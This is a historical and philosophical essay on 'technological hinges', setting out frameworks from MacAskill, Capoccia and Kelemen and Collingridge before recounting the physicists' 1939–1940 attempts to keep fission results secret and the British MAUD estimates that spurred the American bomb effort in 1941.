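# Technological hinges from nuclear weapons to artificial intelligence: which windows were seen, used or missed

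## What a technological hinge is and how to judge one in hindsight

A technological hinge is a short period in which a few people's choices about a new technology can set its course for a long time. The word comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He argued that two centuries of discovery had changed the world faster than ever before, that people would soon have even greater powers over their surroundings and themselves, and that how wisely they acted over the next few centuries would decide whether humanity survived. Five episodes in the history of nuclear weapons, between 1939 and 1972, and three in the history of artificial intelligence, since 2012, are candidates for smaller hinges. In each, scientists, officials or company heads may have had the chance to change how one technology developed. Historians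 disagree about several of these chances, partly because they disagree about what would count as a missed chance.

### Pivotal times and influential times

Parfit mostly asserted the claim, and the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) tried to make it precise enough to assess in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* He measures a time's influentialness by the expected good that one unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time. "Expected" means that each possible result counts in proportion to its probability. "Directly" rules out investing the resources for later use. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so if investment counted, earlier generations would nearly always be more influential. MacAskill has in mind philanthropists choosing between giving now and saving. In the history of a technology, the resource is more often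 a physicist's standing with a minister or a year of an engineer's work.

The measure depends on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the whole future of the human race but no way to know it. This person lived at a pivotal time, when much could change, but not at an influential one, because nobody could have turned the opportunity into expected good. An earlier version of the argument, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), gives a more realistic example. Hunter-gatherers could have done more than people today to speed up technology, but they had no reason to think that inventing things would benefit the distant future. Position also matters. A farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic may live at the most influential moment ever but have no access to its opportunities, so MacAskill ultimately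 refers to the influence of a person at a time.

He also calculates the value of knowledge. Suppose a decision is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the decision maker has a 60% chance of getting it right. Evidence that would raise that chance to 80% would raise the expected value from 0.6 to 0.8, so the evidence is worth up to 0.2. By the same reasoning, someone with a 60% chance should leave the decision to a later person with an 80% chance.

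That reasoning favours waiting, but it assumes that the opportunity will still be there, and at a hinge it may not be. If waiting for the evidence has a probability *q* of losing the opportunity and gaining nothing, then waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *q*), which is better than acting at once only if *q* is below one quarter. Much of the argument in the nuclear and AI cases is in effect about how large *q* is.

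### Critical junctures and the dilemma of control

Political scientists have a related idea, the "critical juncture". Many of them see institutions as going through long periods of path dependence, in which early choices make later change increasingly difficult, with occasional short junctures when more change is possible. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. Whether a period counts as short depends on how much later the outcome is judged, so a decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one the next year. A period can also be a juncture for one institution but not another. For example, a crisis that remakes a country's party system may not change its form of government.

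To compare rival junctures they suggest a score:

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The formula is meant as an aid to thinking, not as something historians should calculate. It helps separate how much a decision changed an outcome's probability from how dramatic the decision was, a distinction that narratives tend to blur. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.33 on the first factor, while a dramatic last-minute decision that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05.

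Capoccia and Kelemen give a European example. Article 177 of the 1958 Treaty of Rome let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that signed did not foresee its effects. It led to a stream of cases that helped turn a treaty organisation into something close to a federation. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a critical juncture. In MacAskill's vocabulary it was pivotal but not influential, since apparently nobody in the negotiations knew what was at stake. They attach much less importance to the court's famous rulings of 1963 and 1964, which gave European law direct force and priority over national law. The court had a standing motive to make such rulings and plenty of cases to make them in, so it might well have made them a little later if it had not done so then. A similar doubt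 applies to many decisions about inventions, which mattered less than their fame suggests if another laboratory would have taken the same step the following year.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why people so rarely control a technology at the right time. While it is young, society could still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A later law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that control becomes harder because people and institutions adjust to the technology, and those who gain from it resist a change of course.

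Collingridge still thought control was possible. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted decisions that people can correct later, and he recommended keeping several technical options alive, limiting how entrenched any one of them becomes, and making systems tolerant of error. He also thought that knowledge about a whole class of similar decisions might help prevent big mistakes with a technology whose workings are still obscure, an assumption behind studying the atomic bomb in order to think about AI.

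### Four hinge conditions

The working test for the cases that follow has four conditions. It draws on all three bodies of work, but none of the writers above proposes it in this form.

1. The stakes are lasting. The choice would shape the technology's course for far longer than it takes to make, usually because of lock-in, the state in which an outcome has become very costly or impossible to reverse.
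2. The outcome is still open. At least two courses are feasible, and the decision would make a real difference to which of them the technology takes.
3. Someone knows it. At least one person understands, on evidence available at the time, that the choice exists and roughly what hangs on it.
4. Those who know have access to the power to act. They hold the decision themselves or can get a hearing from the people who do.

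A window is the period in which a particular choice is still open. It ends with an identifiable event, such as a journal publishing a result or a government testing a weapon. One hinge can contain several windows, which may close at different times.

All four conditions can hold without anybody acting. MacAskill gives the example of a person in 1910 who somehow knew what Hitler would go on to do, had the opportunity to discourage him from entering politics, and chose not to. That person was highly influential even though they changed nothing. In the cases below, a window is used when all four conditions hold and someone acts on it, and missed when any condition fails or nobody acts. A failed attempt still counts as using the window, as does a decision that most people now regret. Capoccia and Kelemen similarly insist that a critical juncture can end with the old order back in place. They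 point out that a scholar who counts only the junctures that led to change discards the cases needed for comparison.

If Collingridge was right that openness and knowledge tend to exclude each other, we would expect most candidate hinges to fail the third condition (knowledge) early and the second (openness) late, with at most a short period between when both hold.

### The temptation to overrate one's own time

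People who believe they live at a hinge have often been wrong, and MacAskill thinks the belief deserves suspicion. He examines the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He says that before looking at any evidence, one should treat oneself as a random draw from all those people, which is called the self-sampling assumption. The chance of being among the top *m* out of *n* is then *m*/*n*. If humanity one day settles a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people are still to come, and the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

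Evidence can overcome a low starting probability, but here it would have to be extraordinarily strong. Raising the probability that this century is decisive from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a randomised trial with a conventionally significant result, MacAskill puts that ratio at around three. The arguments for the claim are informal and concern events that have not happened. He also suspects bias, because present events are more salient than past or future ones, and people who want more done about a danger have a motive to find it large. He cites Li Si, a Qin dynasty statesman who urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". MacAskill's 2019 essay also lists the rise of the great religions, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution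 and the world wars as times when thoughtful people could have believed the same of their own era.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen replied that MacAskill had replaced Parfit's claim with a different one. Parfit called the period a hinge because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes a long future, so anyone who knew it to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction. Mogensen would say instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk that there will be few. This gives a much higher starting probability of being among the top million people. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, in millions. The starting probability is the average of 1/*N* over the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average of *N*. The average of 1/*N* depends mostly on the short futures, whereas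 the average of *N* depends mostly on the long ones. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

Mogensen's correction seems sound as far as it goes, but it only removes an enormous handicap from the claim and supplies no positive evidence for it. The dispute is about the most influential time ever, and calling an episode a hinge in the history of one technology claims far less. To judge that, we compare a few years with the years on either side of them, without counting trillions of future people. MacAskill accepts that rapid growth, and the smallness of today's civilisation next to what it may become, are reasons to think the present unusually influential. Harris's *Summary* of MacAskill's paper notes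 that the claim to live at one enormously influential time among others needs weaker evidence than the claim to live at the most influential. The warning about salience still applies to small hinges, and with some force to memoirs, since people who write them have every reason to remember their own meetings as the ones that counted.

### Judging with hindsight

Historians have the opposite problem from Li Si, because they know how things turned out, and that knowledge can make the outcome seem to have been coming all along. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism". *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003) reprints his 1975 experiments, in which people read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some readers were told no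 outcome. Others read a final sentence saying which of the four had happened, and for most of them it was false. In all 24 comparisons, readers told of an outcome gave it a higher average probability than readers told nothing, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The average estimate for a British victory was 34% among readers told no outcome and 57% among those told that the British had won. Being told an outcome also changed which facts readers thought had been important. In a further experiment, people asked to answer as if they had not known the outcome overestimated what they would have known without it.

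Later results are mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable afterwards, the reverse of Fischhoff's effect, although their memory of what they had expected did drift towards what happened. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who already knew an outcome first gave it an average probability of 59%, then lowered this to 49% when the experimenters told them to judge as if they didn't know it. The bias is therefore less dependable than its reputation suggests, and people may be able to correct for it if they try. Because it looks most worrying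 in recollections, letters and minutes from the time are better evidence than interviews thirty years later.

Even an unbiased historian has to decide whose knowledge to judge by. Mogensen points out that MacAskill says the probabilities in his definition are our own, yet rates past people as less influential because of what they did not know. One fix Mogensen considers is to use the beliefs of the time to work out what people would have chosen if they had been trying to do the most good, and present knowledge to work out how valuable that choice would have been. The hinge conditions can be divided in a similar way. Historians should use present knowledge, including archives that no participant could have read, to judge whether the stakes were lasting and the outcome was open, but rely on the record of the time to judge knowledge and access. For example, a government may race against a rival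 that files later show was far behind. Its fear was reasonable if the evidence at the time supported it, but the race was still avoidable.

Calling an outcome open implies a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if a choice had gone differently. Capoccia and Kelemen favour the "minimal-rewrite rule", which keeps such claims close to the record. The people involved should have had the alternative available, considered it and narrowly rejected it, and the supposed consequence should follow soon enough that other things could plausibly have stayed the same. Their model is the historian Henry Ashby Turner's study of January 1933, the month before Hitler became chancellor of Germany. Turner concluded that a return to full democracy was no longer possible but a military regime was, and that barely a dozen men were free to decide. The rule therefore excludes a counterfactual in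 which Germany was a democracy in 1934, but allows one in which it had a military regime, which the documents can support. Evidence for rejected options can be as good as evidence for chosen ones, because people argue over both in writing.

None of this overcomes the shortage of cases. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, studied how organisations learn from rare events, and observed that they have to balance agreeing on an interpretation against finding a correct one. The methods the paper describes guarantee neither. Five of the eight episodes are nuclear and belong to a single history, in which the same governments, and some of the same people, appear repeatedly. Capoccia and Kelemen add that actors in later junctures may know how earlier ones ended and adjust their behaviour. Officials negotiating in 1946 remembered 1945, and AI researchers have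 read about both. Agreement among these cases is therefore weaker support for a lesson than agreement among eight independent cases would be.

### Nuclear and AI terms

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, the nucleus usually breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy along with two or three more neutrons. If on average exactly one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a reactor. If more than one does, the reaction grows, which makes a bomb possible. If the number of splits doubled at each step, about eighty steps would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235, in roughly a millionth of a second.

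A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, brings enough material together fast enough for a chain reaction to build up before the heat blows the material apart. Getting the material is the hard part. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and separating it takes large plants. The alternative, plutonium, is made in reactors. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb as its trigger. The radiation from the first explosion compresses and heats a second stage containing light elements, whose nuclei fuse, or join together, and release more energy. Designers can make that stage larger or add another, so the explosion has no clear upper limit. The first full-scale test, in 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

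Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly feeding the network text or other data, measuring how far its predictions miss, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding answers and actions that people or automatic checks rate well. Unlike plutonium, the resulting file can be copied by anyone who has it.

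Compute is the number of operations used to train or run a model. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take thousands of specialised chips weeks to perform.

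## Physicists and the secrecy of the chain reaction, 1939–1940

### A patent without a working reaction

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He had recently fled Berlin for London and had just read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist in Britain, considered industrial atomic energy "moonshine". Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that the idea came to him while he was crossing a street. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He also thought of weapons, because he had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the idea, which he later assigned to the Admiralty because he knew no other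 way to keep it secret.

On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein called Szilard's patent "definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor". Szilard was right that neutrons could carry a chain reaction, because they have no electric charge and so the nucleus does not repel them. He was also right that the reaction would grow quickly if each step produced more neutrons than it used, but he knew of no element that behaved this way. In his main example, neutrons passed back and forth between carbon and beryllium by way of a hypothetical double neutron, and each step would have set off only one more. A passage he cut from the final version named uranium and thorium as candidates, but even there he did not imagine that a nucleus could break in two. Wellerstein thinks other physicists had good reason to ignore him at the time. A commenter objected that Rutherford had proposed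 double neutrons in 1920, which makes Szilard look less eccentric, though he still had no element that would work.

It isn't clear what Szilard wanted the patent to do. He said it was meant to keep the idea from becoming public, but in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein says Szilard was mainly trying to get British officials interested enough to fund experiments, and they never were.

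In 1935 Szilard also proposed a pact, writing to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists should share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected most people to think this premature until it was too late, a dilemma that Collingridge described 45 years later. The replies were cool. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists correctly thought his reactions would not work, suspected him of wanting money from the patent, and found secrecy alien to science. By 21 December 1938 Szilard had given up, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that neutrons split uranium.

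### From fission to publication, January to April 1939

Physicists everywhere heard about fission in January 1939, but they did not know whether a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, or how many. Szilard, by then in New York, expected that it did and wanted to keep the answer from Germany. He thought the people most likely to look for it were Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. Szilard then spent a week or more in bed with a cold, and by the time he recovered, Fermi had already talked about the possibility at a private meeting in Washington. According to the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all reached the idea independently within about a week.

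Fermi's first response to the suggestion of secrecy was "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", he said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die. Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions.

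On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that it might become necessary to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if American physicists agreed to do so. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris that he was working on fission, but he did not mention secrecy. The French concluded that they had a competitor, and when weeks passed without a cable, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

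Szilard had meanwhile borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium as a neutron source. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn found that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi's group found the same with a different experiment. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible; the true figure is about 2.5. The Columbia physicists finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. A few days later Fermi, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met in Washington to decide whether to hold the papers back. Fermi wanted to publish, but said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (Esposito, 2008) quotes a later account in which Fermi listed himself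 among the physicists who "agreed privately to delay further publications" and did not mention the argument.

The agreement had hardly begun when news arrived that the French had published. In the 18 March issue of *Nature*, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought the French would have to join the agreement, since the Americans could read French results but the French could not read American ones. Fermi and Szilard left the decision on whether to publish to George Pegram, head of Columbia's physics department, who took some weeks to make it.

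Szilard and his friends used those weeks to organize a scheme for delaying publication. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and close friend of Halban, cabled the terms to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support. A Washington group that had also detected neutrons agreed to cooperate, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*.

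The French answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's neutrons in February. Szilard explained that these were delayed neutrons, a harmless by-product that appears seconds after fission, and asked again. Joliot-Curie cabled back, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now." Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too.

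The second French paper, published in *Nature* on 22 April, put the number of neutrons released per fission at between three and four. This figure was too high, but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. A secret German meeting on fission on 29 April led directly to a War Office project. The same day, the *New York Times* carried an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions.

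### Why one refusal was enough

Weart found that only Columbia and Paris were doing this kind of experiment in March. The work required ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. The two laboratories could therefore have kept the number of neutrons secret for a while if they had agreed to, but one refused. Still, Ord judges that the chain reaction was very easy to think of once fission was known, and somebody else would probably have counted the neutrons before long.

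The French later recalled several reasons for refusing. Joliot-Curie believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. Credit went to whoever published first, and the team needed the reputation to get money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to such an unprecedented pact, and they expected manuscripts circulating in four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. The February news report seems to have mattered less, because they still refused after Szilard corrected it within a day or so.

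They also had little reason to take the senders seriously. As far as they knew, the plan came from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible from Fermi, a leading American or the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States. This counterfactual nearly meets the minimal-rewrite rule. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February about other things, and in March he reluctantly accepted secrecy until he learned of the first French paper. The number of neutrons was still unpublished then, and a letter from him might have kept it secret.

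Bohr opposed secrecy because he believed that science had to be completely open and stand above national disputes. He also thought it was pointless. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) cites Teller's recollection that Bohr insisted nobody would ever succeed in producing nuclear energy. Yet Weart found that Bohr agreed to go along with the plan and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back results, though apparently he didn't post it at once. His opposition deprived the plan of a powerful advocate, but he did not block it.

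Pegram's decision rested partly on a mistake. Szilard had confidentially told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about the Columbia experiments. Rabi discovered that Goldhaber knew and concluded that the news was already out. Pegram also did not know how many other laboratories had agreed. But the French were about to publish the number by then, so Pegram could have protected very little even if he had known all this.

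### American self-censorship in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American scientists kept publishing because the United States was neutral. A letter from Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt had led the government to set up a committee on uranium, and Szilard hoped the committee would also take charge of secrecy. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

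Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he finished a paper concluding that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing it. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government. In a letter forwarded to Roosevelt, Einstein wrote that the paper would be published unless someone held it up.

Two other withheld results mattered more. One concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi "really lost his temper". But Pegram had changed his mind since 1939, and he asked Fermi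 to keep it secret.

The other was a paper that Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, sent to Szilard in late May. Turner pointed out that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which is no use as a bomb material, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and change in several steps into a new element, now called plutonium, which he expected to be fissionable. Separating plutonium from uranium chemically is far easier than separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication by implying that an official effort to withhold such papers was under way, though none yet existed.

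On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the first step towards Turner's element. They had not connected it with fission weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and their protests helped Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who was already arranging a system of review. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history released in 1945, journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to a small committee and told the editors what it had decided. Participation was voluntary. Breit planned to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

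The 1939 scheme, like Breit's, had protected authors' claims to be first, so this protection alone cannot explain why Breit succeeded. By June 1940 the German army was pursuing what was left of the French army, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Unlike Szilard, Breit also had an official position, through the National Academy of Sciences. He needed the cooperation of American journals only, because scientists in Britain and France were already withholding their results.

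### What the secrets were worth

Historians have made large claims about the effect of keeping Fermi's graphite measurement secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. In the usual account, which *Piles of piles* (2020) repeats, this result made the Germans depend on heavy water from Norway, a rare moderator whose supply the Allies repeatedly disrupted. Weart suggests that if Fermi's figure had been published, the Germans might have kept working on graphite and the war might conceivably have gone differently.

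Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, tested the story about Bothe by recalculating the wartime measurements with modern values. A nucleus's likelihood of capturing a neutron is measured in millibarns, and pure carbon has a value of about 3.2. The graphites Fermi's group considered came out between 4.1 and 5.5, and the German sample at 7.7, mainly because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe was right that this graphite was impractical, though he had misjudged carbon itself.

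The number that Fermi withheld was 3.0, which was probably wrong, since a repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, had predicted the same number as Fermi's in December 1939, so the Germans already had it as an estimate, and Bothe's experiment was meant to check it. A measurement by Fermi would have carried more weight and might have led Bothe to look for impurities. But Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, found the boron within a few months anyway. The German army's review of February 1942 mentioned it, and rejected graphite on the grounds that purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

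Park and colleagues think that decision was rational. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, had stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry was short of every kind of coke. The Americans solved the same problem with an exceptionally clean coke from Pennsylvania and the highest production priority in the war economy. There is some evidence against their view. In 1947 a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. That might have corrected the measurement, but a reactor needed far more, and the Americans ordered 250 tons for their first one.

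The Germans might also have overlooked a published result. Soviet physicists correctly measured how well graphite works as a moderator and published this in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that the Germans noticed. A paper by Fermi would have been harder to overlook, so the Soviet example weakens Weart's claim but does not refute it. I would put more weight on the shortage of pure coke, which publication could not have fixed.

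Withholding Turner's paper seems to have hindered Germany even less. According to Ord, German scientists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, about two months after Turner. *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024) records that Fritz Houtermans, another physicist in Germany, reached the same idea using only published work, in a paper he finished in August 1941. The secrecy may have hindered the Soviet Union more, since its physicists learned of plutonium only in 1943, from spies. They then went back to the neptunium paper, which had been in print for three years.

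In her case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Katja Grace concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises the study and adds that this may have made little difference, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Both conclusions seem right. Szilard could not have known about Germany's coke supply, and withholding a few papers was a small sacrifice to guard against a very bad outcome.

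Secrecy also helped Soviet scientists realise that the United States must be working on a bomb, because prominent American physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals. Ord doubts that there was any realistic way to avoid this. Censorship only partly explained the Americans' absence, since most of them had moved to war work and had little else to publish.

### The four conditions

Before 1939 the knowledge condition was not met, because even Szilard did not know of a reaction that would work. From January 1939 he did. He also had some access, since Fermi, Pegram and Joliot-Curie all considered his proposal, though he had no position from which to press it. The outcome was open until 22 April, but the open question was mostly when governments would learn that a chain reaction was possible. The condition of lasting stakes is the weakest, because a few months' delay could have mattered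 for decades if Germany had been close to a bomb, but Germany was not close. On present knowledge, I would say the 1939 window was missed and that missing it did little harm.

In 1940 the physicists got the secrecy they wanted. They expected it to be temporary, but much of it became permanent. Wellerstein traces a line from Szilard's failed scheme through Breit's committee to the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. In MacAskill's terms, the choice to adopt secrecy was pivotal but not influential, because nobody making it knew what it would lead to.

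## The race against a supposed German bomb and the attack on Japan, 1939–1945

### A letter and a slow committee

Besides secrecy, Szilard wanted a government to act before Germany did. On 2 August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had largely written, with encouragement from Teller and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian refugee physicist. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs of a new kind, and added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The halt in sales was good evidence of German interest in uranium. *Piles of piles* records that a conference in Berlin that April had recommended that Germany secure its uranium and ban exports.

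The letter reached Roosevelt in October, and he set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. It achieved very little. Ord puts American spending on the bomb at about $15 million over the next three years and $1.8 billion over the three after that. Grace concluded in a study for MIRI that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail, but he may have blamed himself for more than he caused. The US government eventually acted because of British work.

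### From 44 tons to a pound or two

A lump of uranium explodes only if it is larger than the critical mass, because in a smaller lump too many neutrons escape through the surface for the chain reaction to keep going. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons back, both too heavy for any aircraft of the time to carry.

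Early in 1940 two refugees, Otto Frisch from Austria and Rudolf Peierls from Germany, were working together in Birmingham. Frisch had helped to explain fission. Both men were officially enemy aliens, and according to Mark Chadwick's *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), the authorities let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar. They calculated the critical mass of pure uranium-235, using the fast neutrons that come straight from fission, and got about 600 grams.

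Ord treats Perrin's 44 tons as an earlier estimate of the same quantity. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) suggests that Perrin had calculated for ordinary uranium, and that the breakthrough came when Frisch asked about uranium-235 alone. If so, most of the drop from tons to grams came from considering uranium-235 alone, and very little from better measurement.

The new answer was also badly wrong. The true critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is 46 kilograms, more than 75 times as much. The result is very sensitive to cross sections, which measure how likely a nucleus is to react with a passing neutron. If all the cross sections double, neutrons travel half as far between collisions, so a sphere of half the radius is enough, and it weighs an eighth as much. Frisch and Peierls took the fission cross section for fast neutrons to be 10 barns, but the modern value is 1.2. Mark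 Chadwick thinks a Paris measurement misled them, because it covered every kind of neutron collision in ordinary uranium and not only fission.

James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, soon noticed the error. An American measurement implied a cross section of only about 0.4 barns. He suspected this was too low, since the size of the nucleus suggested about 1.7 barns, and he started experiments in Liverpool to check.

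By then the British government was paying attention. Frisch and Peierls had sent it a secret memorandum in March 1940, and it responded by setting up a committee under George Thomson, with the code name MAUD. The committee reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war". Set against what happened, the early estimates look like this:

| Estimate | Figure at the time | Later or actual figure |
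|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940: critical mass of uranium-235 | 0.6 kg | 46 kg |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940: energy of a bomb | about 10,000 tons of TNT | about 13,000 (Hiroshima) and 21,000 (Nagasaki) |
| MAUD, 1941: uranium-235 in a bomb | 10 kg | about 51 kg |
| MAUD, 1941: energy of a bomb | 3,600 tons of TNT | about 13,000 |
| MAUD, 1941: plant for ten bombs a year | $20 million | at least $870 million, for about six a year |
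| MAUD, 1941: running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million |

The physicists' most accurate estimate was of the size of the explosion. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) finds the 1940 figure within a factor of about two of both wartime bombs, and adds that many copies of the memorandum give a number a hundred times too large because of a transcription error. Their least accurate estimate was of cost, which is roughly the amount of uranium-235 in a bomb multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram. MAUD's figure for the amount was about five times too low and its figure for the separation cost was, by implication, about fourteen times too low, which together make the seventyfold error in running costs.

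Ord compares a government in this position to a bidder in an auction where everyone pays but only the winner gets anything, because it could spend a fortune and still have no weapon. A government that knew the true cost in 1941 might well have hesitated longer, so MAUD's underestimate probably helped its case.

### Oliphant's trip and the American commitment

The British sent their findings to Washington and heard nothing. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over in the late summer of 1941 to ask why, and found that Briggs had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. They had needed it, because for two years the Americans had not considered a bomb that used fast neutrons. A bomb that used slow neutrons would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split.

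Oliphant went directly to Lawrence at Berkeley, and both men pressed the case in Washington. On 9 October Roosevelt approved a serious effort. By then Soviet intelligence had a summary of the British MAUD report, which John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, had passed on in September. Moscow therefore learned of the report's conclusions at about the same time as most of the American scientists who were supposed to act on them.

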